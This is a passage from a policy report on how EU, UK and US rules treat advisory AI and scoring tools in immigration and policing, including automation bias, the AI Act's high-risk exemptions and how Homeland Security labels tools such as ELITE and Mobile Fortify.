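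The replies do little to weaken his proposal that agencies publish evidence that a tool and its human oversight work, and get public approval, before using the tool. Dane County tested its tool properly and found that it changed some decisions without improving the results. A rule requiring a human decision would not have revealed this. His claim that oversight rules make flawed tools more acceptable is plausible, but he supports it with examples and does not measure it.

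### Officers with a daily target

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that suited them, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Visa officers are trained staff doing their own job, so they should be less prone to the bias than most people in experiments. But they may still be prone to it, because an officer with a target of 80 decisions a day tries to finish as many tasks as possible, as paid online workers do.

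Other research has similar findings. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others reduces it. Judges answer for their decisions more publicly than visa officers do, since their names are on public rulings and few applicants learn who refused their visa. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. That is relevant to systems in which one choice takes more work than the other, such as the Home Office's IPIC screen, or the UK visa queue, where a file that a junior officer refers to a senior colleague doesn't count towards the day's target.

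None of these experiments varied a daily target, and each kind of evidence has a different gap.

| Evidence | What it can tell us about visa officers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance or override rate | How often officers depart from a label | Whether the label changed any decision |
| Score shown or hidden at random | Its net effect on real decisions | The effect of unequal time, unless the trial varies that too |
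| Court records before and after a tool | Effects over several years, including fading use | Other changes made at the same time |
| Experiments with invented cases | Why people defer, and to which advice | Fatigue, managers and real consequences |
| Staff interviews | Whether officers find a tool useful | Influence they don't notice |

The Home Office could easily fill the most important gap. It labels about 1,640 visit applications a day as complex, according to the last inspection. If it showed officers the label on 10,000 of these and hid it on another 10,000, it could detect a two-percentage-point difference in the refusal rate. That many applications arrive in less than two weeks. Staff would have to mix in some non-complex files so that officers couldn't guess the label from the queue.

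A trial like that would measure only how the label affects an officer's judgement. To measure the effect of time as well, managers could randomly choose which days officers worked to the shorter or longer target. If refusals rose with the longer target even when the label was hidden, officers were finding more grounds for refusal through extra scrutiny. If refusals rose when the label was shown but the target stayed the same, officers were treating the label as evidence, which the Home Office tells them not to do.

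## 2023 to 2026: new EU and UK laws and their exemptions for supporting tools

The EU's AI Act largely avoids the difficulty of proving how much an official relied on a score, because it classifies systems by their purpose. A system meant for a use on the Act's list of sensitive uses counts as "high-risk", and its makers and users take on extra duties even if an official makes every decision. The Act exempts some supporting tools, but suppliers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. The UK has kept a test based on the human's part in the decision.

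### The list of high-risk uses

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including policing and migration. The table gives an example of a tool for each use in those two areas, though EU law does not govern the British tool.

| Area | High-risk use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | Assessing a person's risk of becoming a crime victim | Spain's VioGén |
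| Policing | Assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending | Durham's HART |
| Policing | Profiling people during investigations | Software that flags online users as possible extremists |
| Policing | Judging the reliability of evidence | Software that checks whether a video has been altered |
| Migration | Assessing the risk posed by someone who wants to enter or has entered | The Dutch visa profile |
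| Migration | Helping officials examine asylum, visa or residence applications | Software that looks for forged documents |
| Migration | Detecting or identifying people, apart from checking travel documents | Live facial recognition at a border crossing |
| Both | Lie detectors and similar tools | Software that analyses a traveller's voice in an interview |

High-risk systems are allowed, but the provider (the organisation that supplies the system) must show that it works accurately and that someone has assessed and reduced the risks to people's rights.

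The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", so a provider cannot make a system low-risk by adding a reviewer. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, adding a real reviewer takes a decision outside the rule. The Commission gives its reason in its discussion of lie detectors, where it writes that automation bias may lead the person making the final decision to rely too heavily on the output.

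The guidelines are not law. In the introductory part of the guidelines, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Some of the examples may also change, because the Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance company Secure Privacy.

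### Four exemptions and the profiling clause

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider treat a system on the list as not high-risk if it does one of four limited jobs. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces the conditions in *Article 6*. The examples below come from the draft guidelines.

| Exempt job | Example that qualifies | What would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Putting visa documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
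| Improving work that a person has finished | Correcting the grammar of a written decision | Adding reasons the official did not give |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking completed files for inconsistencies | Proposing an outcome in a live case |
| Preparing for an assessment | Transcribing, translating or neutrally summarising an interview | Judging credibility or suggesting the next step |

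The Commission says providers must read these conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But a provider that meets one condition does not have to show that its system is harmless.

The exemption for summaries could be important in asylum cases, because an EU asylum agency could treat a tool like the one in the Home Office's 2024 pilot as exempt if the tool was meant to produce neutral summaries. The Commission would withdraw the exemption from a tool that adds things the applicant never said, but the Commission doesn't address omissions, which can harm a claim just as much.

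A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exemptions. The Act borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling, so this exclusion applies whether or not a human takes part. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using those facts to predict their behaviour is. The Commission expects the exclusion to rule out exemptions for most tools that assess the risk posed by travellers.

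The clause protects officials too. Software that checks recruitment decisions for departures from earlier patterns would normally be exempt, but in one of the Commission's examples it loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Software that an immigration service used to find out which of its officers deferred too readily to a score might lose the exemption for the same reason.

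### The Dutch visa profile, step by step

The Dutch foreign ministry says its IOB system, which puts some visa applicants on an "intensive track", only advises officers. Applying the Act's test to the system takes five steps.

1. *Is any part of it AI?* Officials wrote its "if-then" rules, and in one example the Commission treats a rule-based program as not being AI. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types of AI, so hand-written rules do not settle the question. The part of IOB that generates new profiles from current data seems the likeliest to count. If no part does, the Act does not apply, however much the tool affects applicants.
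2. *Is its purpose on the list?* Yes, because it assesses the risk of irregular migration. One of the Commission's examples is software that ranks visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying, using nationality and similar facts, and sends some groups to "intensive tracks". The Commission names no country, but the description fits IOB closely.
3. *Does it do only one of the four exempt jobs?* The ministry could call the sorting preparatory. But the Commission exempts software that assigns visa files to staff only if it uses public, objective criteria and does not assess the application or determine "the applicable procedural track". IOB determines the track.
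4. *Does it profile people?* Yes. It uses nationality, age group, sex and other details to predict whether a person is a risk. This would make it high-risk even if the ministry had won the argument at step 3.
5. *Is it banned outright?* Probably not. The Commission says that a ranking like this becomes banned "social scoring" only if it amounts to a general score of people's behaviour over time and across contexts, and leads to worse treatment.

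IOB is therefore high-risk if any relevant part of it is AI. The same would probably be true of CARS, the UK's visa-routing system, if EU law applied to it, since it also labels individual applicants by comparing them with risk profiles.

The test is weakest at its first step. VioGén, the Home Office's IPIC tool and ICE's detention software all rely on fixed rules or formulas. Tools like these can affect people as much as machine learning does, but their owners could argue that the Act doesn't cover them. Agencies therefore have a reason to describe their software as ordinary rather than as AI.

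The Commission has anticipated one version of this argument with an example in which AI works out overstay rates by route and season, and an ordinary program then uses those rates to flag named travellers. Neither part is high-risk alone, because the first produces only statistics and the second is not AI. The Commission says it will treat the two as a single high-risk system so that providers cannot avoid the Act's requirements by splitting a system up. Canada's visitor visa triage also combines machine learning with fixed rules, and an EU agency that copied it could not rely on the fixed rules alone to stay outside the Act.

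### Flagging the car instead of the driver

Annex III's risk categories cover assessments of people, so a tool that assesses something closely linked to a person, such as their vehicle, can fall outside them. The AI Act Service Desk describes two versions of a border system that reads number plates and measures journey times. The system is high-risk if it reports that a named traveller may be an irregular migrant because the journey was unusually long, but not if it flags the vehicle for a technical inspection. The Commission adds that guards may then check the passengers as a standard consequence of the stop without this making the system's output an assessment of them.

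A family in a slow car could therefore face the same questions at the same checkpoint under either version. The distinction makes sense for a system that looks for stolen vehicles, but it works badly if nearly every flagged car leads to an identity check, because the flag then works as a risk score for whoever is inside. The Commission limits the exemption to output that guards use strictly as "vehicle-level logistics", and a regulator could test this by counting how many stops ended with only a technical inspection.

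For a similar reason, the list does not cover forecasts of crime in a street or neighbourhood. It also does not cover a system that selects a whole flight for health checks, as long as everyone on board gets the same treatment. That condition is a useful safeguard because software that picks individual passengers is covered.

### A register that applicants cannot read

Under Article 6(3), the provider makes the first judgement about whether its system is exempt. Before launching an exempt system, the provider must record in writing which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone, and must enter the system in an EU database. Some border agencies and police forces supply their own software, as the 2026 amendments recognise, so they decide whether their own tools are exempt.

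National regulators, called market surveillance authorities, can ask for the written assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documents through these regulators. But a regulator needs some reason to look at a particular tool.

The database could supply that reason. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to end registration for exempt systems, but the Parliament and the member states' governments refused and simplified the form instead, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary of the amendments by the law firm Cooley. Under the proposal, a provider could have exempted its own system without telling anyone.

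Article 49 of the Act, however, puts registrations for policing and migration in a restricted section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries also contain fewer details. A visa applicant therefore can't find out whether an agency has exempted the tool that sorted the application, or on what grounds.

The likely reason for secrecy, as with the Home Office's risk profiles, is that offenders could adapt. That reason is much weaker for a tool's existence, its purpose and the exemption it relies on than for the facts that trigger a check. The Dutch government already describes IOB in its own public register and has kept using it.

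### The ban on predicting crime "solely" from a profile

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has banned AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. In this ban, "solely" refers to what the prediction is based on, while in Article 22 of the GDPR it refers to who makes the decision. An authority can therefore avoid the ban by adding a fact to the basis for the prediction, rather than by adding an official to the decision.

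The verifiable facts that link a person to a crime do not have to include a conviction. *Law Enforcement*, a page of examples from the AI Act Service Desk, describes police calculating how likely detained young suspects are to reoffend and using the score to help decide what to do with them. The Commission regards this system as high-risk but lawful, because police make the assessment after detaining someone and so already have such facts. Durham's HART would be lawful by the same reasoning, since it scored people after arrest and relied mostly on their criminal history.

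But police sometimes arrest the wrong person. Chicago's list would test the limits of this reasoning, because it scored everyone arrested at least once in a four-year period, including people who had never been convicted. If any past arrest is enough, the ban protects mainly people with no police record. Fewer residents would have that protection in neighbourhoods that officers patrol heavily.

The examples also leave unclear how much the added fact must count. Suppose a model takes 95 per cent of a person's score from age, postcode and family background, and the rest from one old arrest. On a literal reading, the prediction doesn't rest solely on a profile. A court might instead ask how much the prediction depends on the profile, as the EU's judges did in the SCHUFA case when they asked how strongly a lender relied on a credit score. No ruling has yet applied that approach to the ban, so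 police forces have little guidance.

At borders, whether a tool is banned can depend on what the agency says it predicts. The Commission says that software which infers "criminal intent" from a traveller's gaze or speech may fall under the ban. If the same software is meant to assess the risk of irregular migration, it may be high-risk rather than banned. An agency that wants to keep such a tool therefore has a reason to call it a migration tool.

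The Act's ban on live facial recognition also depends on place. It covers law enforcement use in publicly accessible places, with exceptions for finding victims of certain crimes and missing people, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. The Commission does not count a border crossing point as publicly accessible. In an airport, the ban applies in the public halls but not at passport control, where cameras are likely to be classed as high-risk instead. The UK's trials at the port of Holyhead were border operations, so an EU country might not need any of the exceptions to copy them.

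### Duties that start in 2027, or 2030

The main duties for the uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the EU adopted amendments that postponed them because the technical standards for compliance were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory bodies.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, including the one on crime prediction |
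| 2 December 2027 | The main duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including policing and migration |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for public authorities' older systems |

A system already in use on 2 December 2027 is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that public authorities must bring their older systems into compliance by August 2030 even if they change nothing. The 2030 date appears in a paragraph about systems already in use, so reading it as a deadline for only those systems fits the text better, although Cooley describes it as the deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems in general.

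On that reading, a visa service that launches a scoring tool in November 2027 has almost three years to comply, while one that launches the same tool two months later must comply from the first day. The Dutch ministry could run IOB until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties, provided it did not significantly change the design after the rules started. This gives agencies a reason to launch early and then postpone improvements. Canada's directive creates a similar incentive by exempting older software.

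### The UK's test and the people it leaves out

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. The new test is whether a decision had "no meaningful human involvement". As under the old rule, a visa decision falls outside the test if an officer genuinely reviews the application after software has labelled it.

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, raised the main objection to this approach in response to an earlier bill. In its *Evidence submission on the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023), it told a parliamentary committee that the bill would reverse the presumption in Article 22 by allowing solely automated decisions unless they used especially sensitive data, such as health records. In return, people would have a right to learn that a decision was automated, receive information about it and ask for a human review.

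Those safeguards would not have covered anyone whose case an official had reviewed. The requirement to tell people that software had refused them would not have applied if an officer had seen a red label and then made the refusal. The charity wanted the safeguards to apply whenever automation "plays a significant role" in a decision, even with human review. It also wanted agencies to explain how the tool works and what part it played. Its reasoning also applies to the 2025 Act, because any test that depends on the absence of a human leaves out these cases.

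Its best example is the Home Office's tool for finding sham marriages. According to a Home Office equality assessment, the tool flagged about 10 per cent of Indian couples, 15 per cent of Pakistani couples and between 20 and 25 per cent of Bulgarian and Greek couples. In a 2023 freedom of information case, a tribunal accepted that the tool showed *prima facie* indirect discrimination, an unequal effect that the department would have to justify. The figures alone don't show that the tool was wrong about any couple, since the real rate of sham marriages may differ between nationalities. But the Home Office did not tell couples that software had selected them for investigation, so they had no reason to ask it for a justification.

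The charity also cites later figures for the visa streaming tool. In 2019 Croydon refused 45 per cent of Red applications and 0.5 per cent of Green ones, compared with 51 and 3.6 per cent in early 2017. Red applicants went from 14 times as likely to be refused as Green applicants to 90 times as likely, mostly because officers had almost stopped refusing Green applicants. The tool may have become better at picking out safe applications, or officers may have begun to trust the colour more. Because officers made all of these decisions, a regulator enforcing a rule that applies only when no human is meaningfully involved would have no reason to find out which explanation is right.

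A broader rule would also have problems. More than half of Croydon's Red applicants still received a visa in 2019, so the Home Office could have argued that the colour did not play a "significant" role. Agencies would also have to explain their use of many harmless tools, or spend time arguing about which ones were harmless. Canada's rule uses the wider word "assists", which makes it harder to argue that a tool's role was too small to count, but it has not prevented a dispute over Chinook.

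Some data protection rules already cover advisory tools, and the 2023 bill would have weakened two of them. One requires organisations to write an impact assessment before risky processing. Under the bill, they would have had to summarise the purpose of the processing but no longer describe how it worked. This would have affected visa applicants, because the Home Office had promised, when it settled the challenge to the streaming tool, to disclose the assessment for any replacement.

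The other was the right to ask an organisation for one's own data. The bill would have let organisations refuse requests that were "vexatious or excessive". The charity pointed to the Gangs Violence Matrix, a Metropolitan Police database that gave risk ratings to people it linked to gangs. In 2018 the data protection regulator found serious breaches of the law, including failures to distinguish between high-risk and low-risk people. Police had listed some people only because they were victims of gang crime. In 2022 the force settled a case brought by the campaign group Liberty and agreed to let people apply to learn whether they were listed. Until then, people on the Matrix could find out that police had rated them only by requesting their own data. Rules about solely automated decisions would not have helped them if officers chose for themselves whom to stop.

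## 2024 to 2026: US rules that turn on how much a tool counts

The Public Law Project wanted British safeguards to apply whenever automation plays a significant role in a decision, even if an official reviews it. US federal agencies have worked under a roughly similar rule since 2024. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs agencies' internal operations, requires safeguards for AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. The rule still covers a tool when an official is in charge of the decision, but not if the agency using the tool finds that its output counted for little.

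### Two memos and one test

OMB set out the principal-basis test in March 2024, under President Biden, in memo M-24-10. President Trump's OMB replaced that memo with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. The new memo merged two categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, into one called "high-impact", and gave less priority to bias. It kept the principal-basis test and the order to stop using any covered tool that lacks the safeguards. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, found the continuity more striking than the changes, though Friedler had contributed to the Biden memo and may be inclined to see its influence.

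The 2025 wording is wider than Europe's "solely" in two ways. It refers to *a* principal basis, so a decision can have several, and OMB states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But OMB does not define "principal", and under a footnote AI can be part of a sensitive process without meeting the test. If a risk score is the second most important of five factors an officer weighs, it is unclear from the memo whether the score is a principal basis.

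To limit such arguments, the memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including law enforcement risk assessments of individuals, facial recognition, and risk assessments of foreign nationals for immigration, asylum or detention. An agency can still rebut the presumption for a particular tool.

The rules also cover only AI, and the 2025 memo excludes software that follows only human-defined rules. ICE's Risk Classification Assessment added up points by fixed rules, so it probably wouldn't be covered, however closely supervisors followed it. In *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), its reply to comments on the first draft, OMB declined to cover automated decision systems that don't use AI. It also kept an exemption for national security systems, despite warnings that agencies could use the exemption to shield immigration tools.

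### Who decides, and what follows

Each agency has a chief AI officer. The two memos give that officer different degrees of control over exemptions.

| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Who may find that a listed use does not meet the test | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Who may waive a safeguard | Only the chief AI officer | Only the chief AI officer |
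| Relief for particular tools | OMB could extend the deadline by up to a year | Limited pilot programmes are exempt |
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The 2025 wording could let someone in the office that wants a tool decide that it is exempt, though the chief AI officer may reverse that. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the chief AI officer still reviews each use, so the change may have made little difference there.

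A high-impact tool brings these duties under the 2025 memo:

- The agency must test the tool before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks.
- It must write an impact assessment. Someone at the agency who did not help to develop the tool reviews it, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
- It must monitor the tool for harmful effects and train the staff who use it.
- It must provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
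- People affected must have a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
- Users and the public must be able to give feedback, where appropriate.

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Biden memo, also told agencies not to use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. The 2025 list of duties does not include this instruction.

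A waiver requires a written finding that a safeguard would increase risk overall or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Commenters feared that chief AI officers would have too much discretion over waivers, and OMB responded by requiring public summaries and yearly certification. But an agency needs no waiver if it decides that a tool is not a principal basis for its decisions. In December 2024, DHS (2024) reported 39 uses that affected safety or rights, five extensions and no waivers. It had found that another 27 uses did not meet the definitions.

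OMB also declined to commit itself in advance to penalties, such as withholding budget approval, for agencies that ignore the rules.

### How Homeland Security labels its tools

Agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI. The inventory DHS posted in January 2026 listed 205 active uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The department labelled 51 high-impact, 108 not high-impact, and 46 "presumed high-impact but determined not". For most of those 46, the reason it gave was that the tool only supported a decision.

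Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that even before the Trump administration, DHS had labelled tools as not affecting rights because a person reviewed the output. That reason fits a "solely" rule better than this one, because an output that a person reviews can still be a principal basis for a decision.

The table shows how the January inventory described ICE's use of four tools. Palantir, a data analysis company, supplied the second and third.

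| Tool | What it produces | Who acts on it | Label | Required assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Score | A score from 1 to 5 for the risk of absconding | Officers reviewing people under supervision | High-impact | Recorded as done |
| ELITE | Leads with addresses extracted from records | Officers who plan arrests | Presumed high-impact but determined not | Not required |
| Tip processing | A summary and a suggested case category | Tip-line analysts | Not high-impact | Not required |
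| Mobile Fortify | Possible identity matches | Officers in the field | High-impact | "In-progress" |

### The Hurricane Score

ICE supervises some people outside detention while their cases continue. From February 2019 it used the Hurricane Score to estimate who was likely to disappear. An officer or analyst entered facts about a person's case and conduct, and a statistical model trained on closed cases used these, along with the person's age and sex, to calculate the score. Officers could consider the score when deciding whether to tighten or loosen supervision, including which tracking technology to use.

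In its inventory entry for the *Hurricane Score*, DHS recorded testing, an impact assessment and an independent review by the chief AI officer. It acknowledged that a false positive could affect someone's supervision "if relied upon as a primary factor", but said officers reduced that risk by treating the score as one of many factors.

The high-impact label was the cautious choice, because many agencies have argued that a score is only advisory if it is "one of many factors." The label also implies that an output can be a principal basis without being the main one. That reading would make some of the department's other exemptions harder to defend.

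The safeguards did little for people who thought their score was wrong. The department wrote that law, operational limits or government guidance ruled out an appeal, but did not say which. The memo allows this by requiring appeals only "when appropriate".

### The addresses in ELITE

ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) has been in use since June 2025. Its language models extract addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records. In *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, DHS says ELITE is not high-impact because the AI's output is "limited to normalized address data" and officers check the output before acting.

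404 Media's *'ELITE'*, based on internal ICE material and an official's testimony, makes the tool sound more powerful. The report describes a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their address. ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain may live.

Both descriptions may be accurate. The memo tells agencies to evaluate "the AI's specific output", and the AI may only read the addresses while ordinary software draws the map. An agency that tests each component separately could find that no AI component is a principal basis for any decision, even if the whole product largely determines where officers go. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat a similar combination of AI and ordinary software as one high-risk system.

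The department's strongest argument is that an address doesn't affect whether ICE may lawfully arrest someone. A clerk could find the same address in the same file. But ICE can't visit everyone it could arrest in a city. If officers start with the addresses they are surest of, the software has helped determine whom they visit. A wrong address can also send officers to the home of someone who was never on the list.

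The second reason, that officers check the output, is weaker. DHS gave the high-impact label to a CBP tool that searches social media for threats, even though officers also verify that tool's results and do not use them as the "sole basis" for action, according to its DHS entry, *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*.

### Tips from the public

Palantir's tip-processing tool received the lowest label, which carries no presumption to rebut. According to DHS's entry, *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a language model summarises each web tip in English and recommends a category from a fixed list, so that staff can act faster on tips in urgent categories. The label is defensible because the tool sorts messages rather than people, but a tip may accuse a named person, and its category can affect how soon an analyst reads it. The entry contains no justification for the label.

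### Mobile Fortify

With Mobile Fortify, an officer can photograph a face or an identity document, or capture fingerprints without touching the person. The app sends the images to CBP, whose systems search government records and return possible matches with biographical details. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images and that agents have used them while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

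DHS accepted that the app was high-impact. In DHS's January entry, *Mobile Fortify*, ICE listed every safeguard as still in progress, including testing, the impact assessment, training and an appeal process, although officers had been using the app since 20 May 2025. The memo requires an impact assessment "before deploying" a high-impact tool, but also gives agencies a year to document that they have put the safeguards in place. ICE could cite that year, but this reading makes "before deploying" almost meaningless for a tool launched during it.

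ICE also noted it did not own, train or test the matching models, which belong to CBP. As with the German credit scores, the organisation that acts on the result does not control how the software produces it.

In a November 2025 coalition letter, the campaign group EPIC (2025) and its allies wrote that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app, although the initial screening document indicated that one was required. They also cited an earlier DHS policy against using a face match as the sole basis for enforcement.

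Local police, who may be outside the memo's scope, are also getting the technology. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports that some already have access to such an app and describes a DHS document with plans to issue the technology to local police. The memo applies to AI that agencies use or that others use on their behalf. CBP's matching systems remain covered if the scans go through them, but it is unclear whether a local officer who scans a driver is acting on behalf of ICE.

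### After the April deadline

DHS missed its 3 April 2026 deadline for publishing its safeguards. Its July inventory update filled in most of the missing information on high-impact tools, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The department may have had the safeguards in place by April and published them late, or it may have kept using tools that the memo required it to stop using.

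It also changed several labels:

- CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers to "determined not" high-impact, gave no reason and deleted the safeguards it had listed.
- DHS downgraded a visa database with facial recognition, explaining that it was an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision.
- ICE moved its licence plate tool back to "pilot" and removed its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". The tool had been operational since September 2025.
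- The Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, upgraded one of its screening tools to high-impact.

The licence plate change could serve as a workaround, because pilots limited in scale and duration are exempt from the safeguards. ICE may have cut back the tool's use, but it published no explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether anything changed except the label.

ICE retired the Hurricane Score at the same time. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, guessed that it had not helped the agency as intended. Officers still have to decide how closely to supervise people, but the inventory no longer lists an active score for that purpose.

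### What the auditors found

In 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that DHS had not verified the accuracy of the cybersecurity entries in its AI inventory. DHS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024).

A year later the department's inspector general praised its progress on AI policy but identified 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI, privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that DHS had "limited evidence" that its AI use met federal requirements, and no formal process for checking the data it reported. These findings are more serious for anyone relying on the labels. The inspector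 general also found 66 uses that the department had at first left out, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

In a 2023 report, GAO made ten recommendations on training and policy, including that ICE regularly monitor its investigators who used facial recognition services. The agencies accepted all ten, but ICE's training for Mobile Fortify was still unfinished in January 2026.

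### A threshold tested on employers

New York City's Local Law 144 offers some evidence of what happens when organisations judge for themselves how much a tool influences their decisions. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain hiring software to commission a yearly bias audit of it, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

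The city's rules define this more exactly than OMB defines "principal". A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, the law applies if the score counts for 40 per cent and an interview and a work test count for 30 each. It no longer applies if the employer changes the weights to 30, 35 and 35, although the score may still determine who gets the job.

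In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues published a study in which 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law, a situation they called "null compliance". An employer with no audit might be ignoring the rules, might not use such software, or might have decided that its software played too small a part in its decisions for the rules to apply.

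The published audits were also probably unrepresentative. Nearly all reported that the less successful group's selection or scoring rate was more than four-fifths of the more successful group's. A common rule of thumb treats a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination. Employers with worse results could have stopped using the tool or concluded that the law did not cover it.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years, and candidates are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer used.

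Migrants have the same difficulty, because a person arrested at home is unlikely to know that ELITE supplied the address and has no reason to question the tool's label. Federal agencies, like employers, first decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, so a low number of tools classified as high-impact is weak evidence of low risk.

The comparison has limits. Employers outside Local Law 144 need not publish anything, while federal agencies must list even exempt tools and summarise why they exempted them. Wright's students found no audit for 373 employers and could not tell which of them were outside the law. Anyone can count the department's 46 exemptions and compare the one for ELITE with press reports. Employers may also give each criterion a fixed weight that an auditor can check. An ICE officer who considers a score "along with many other factors" has no fixed weights, so testing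 the label would require comparing decisions made with and without the score.
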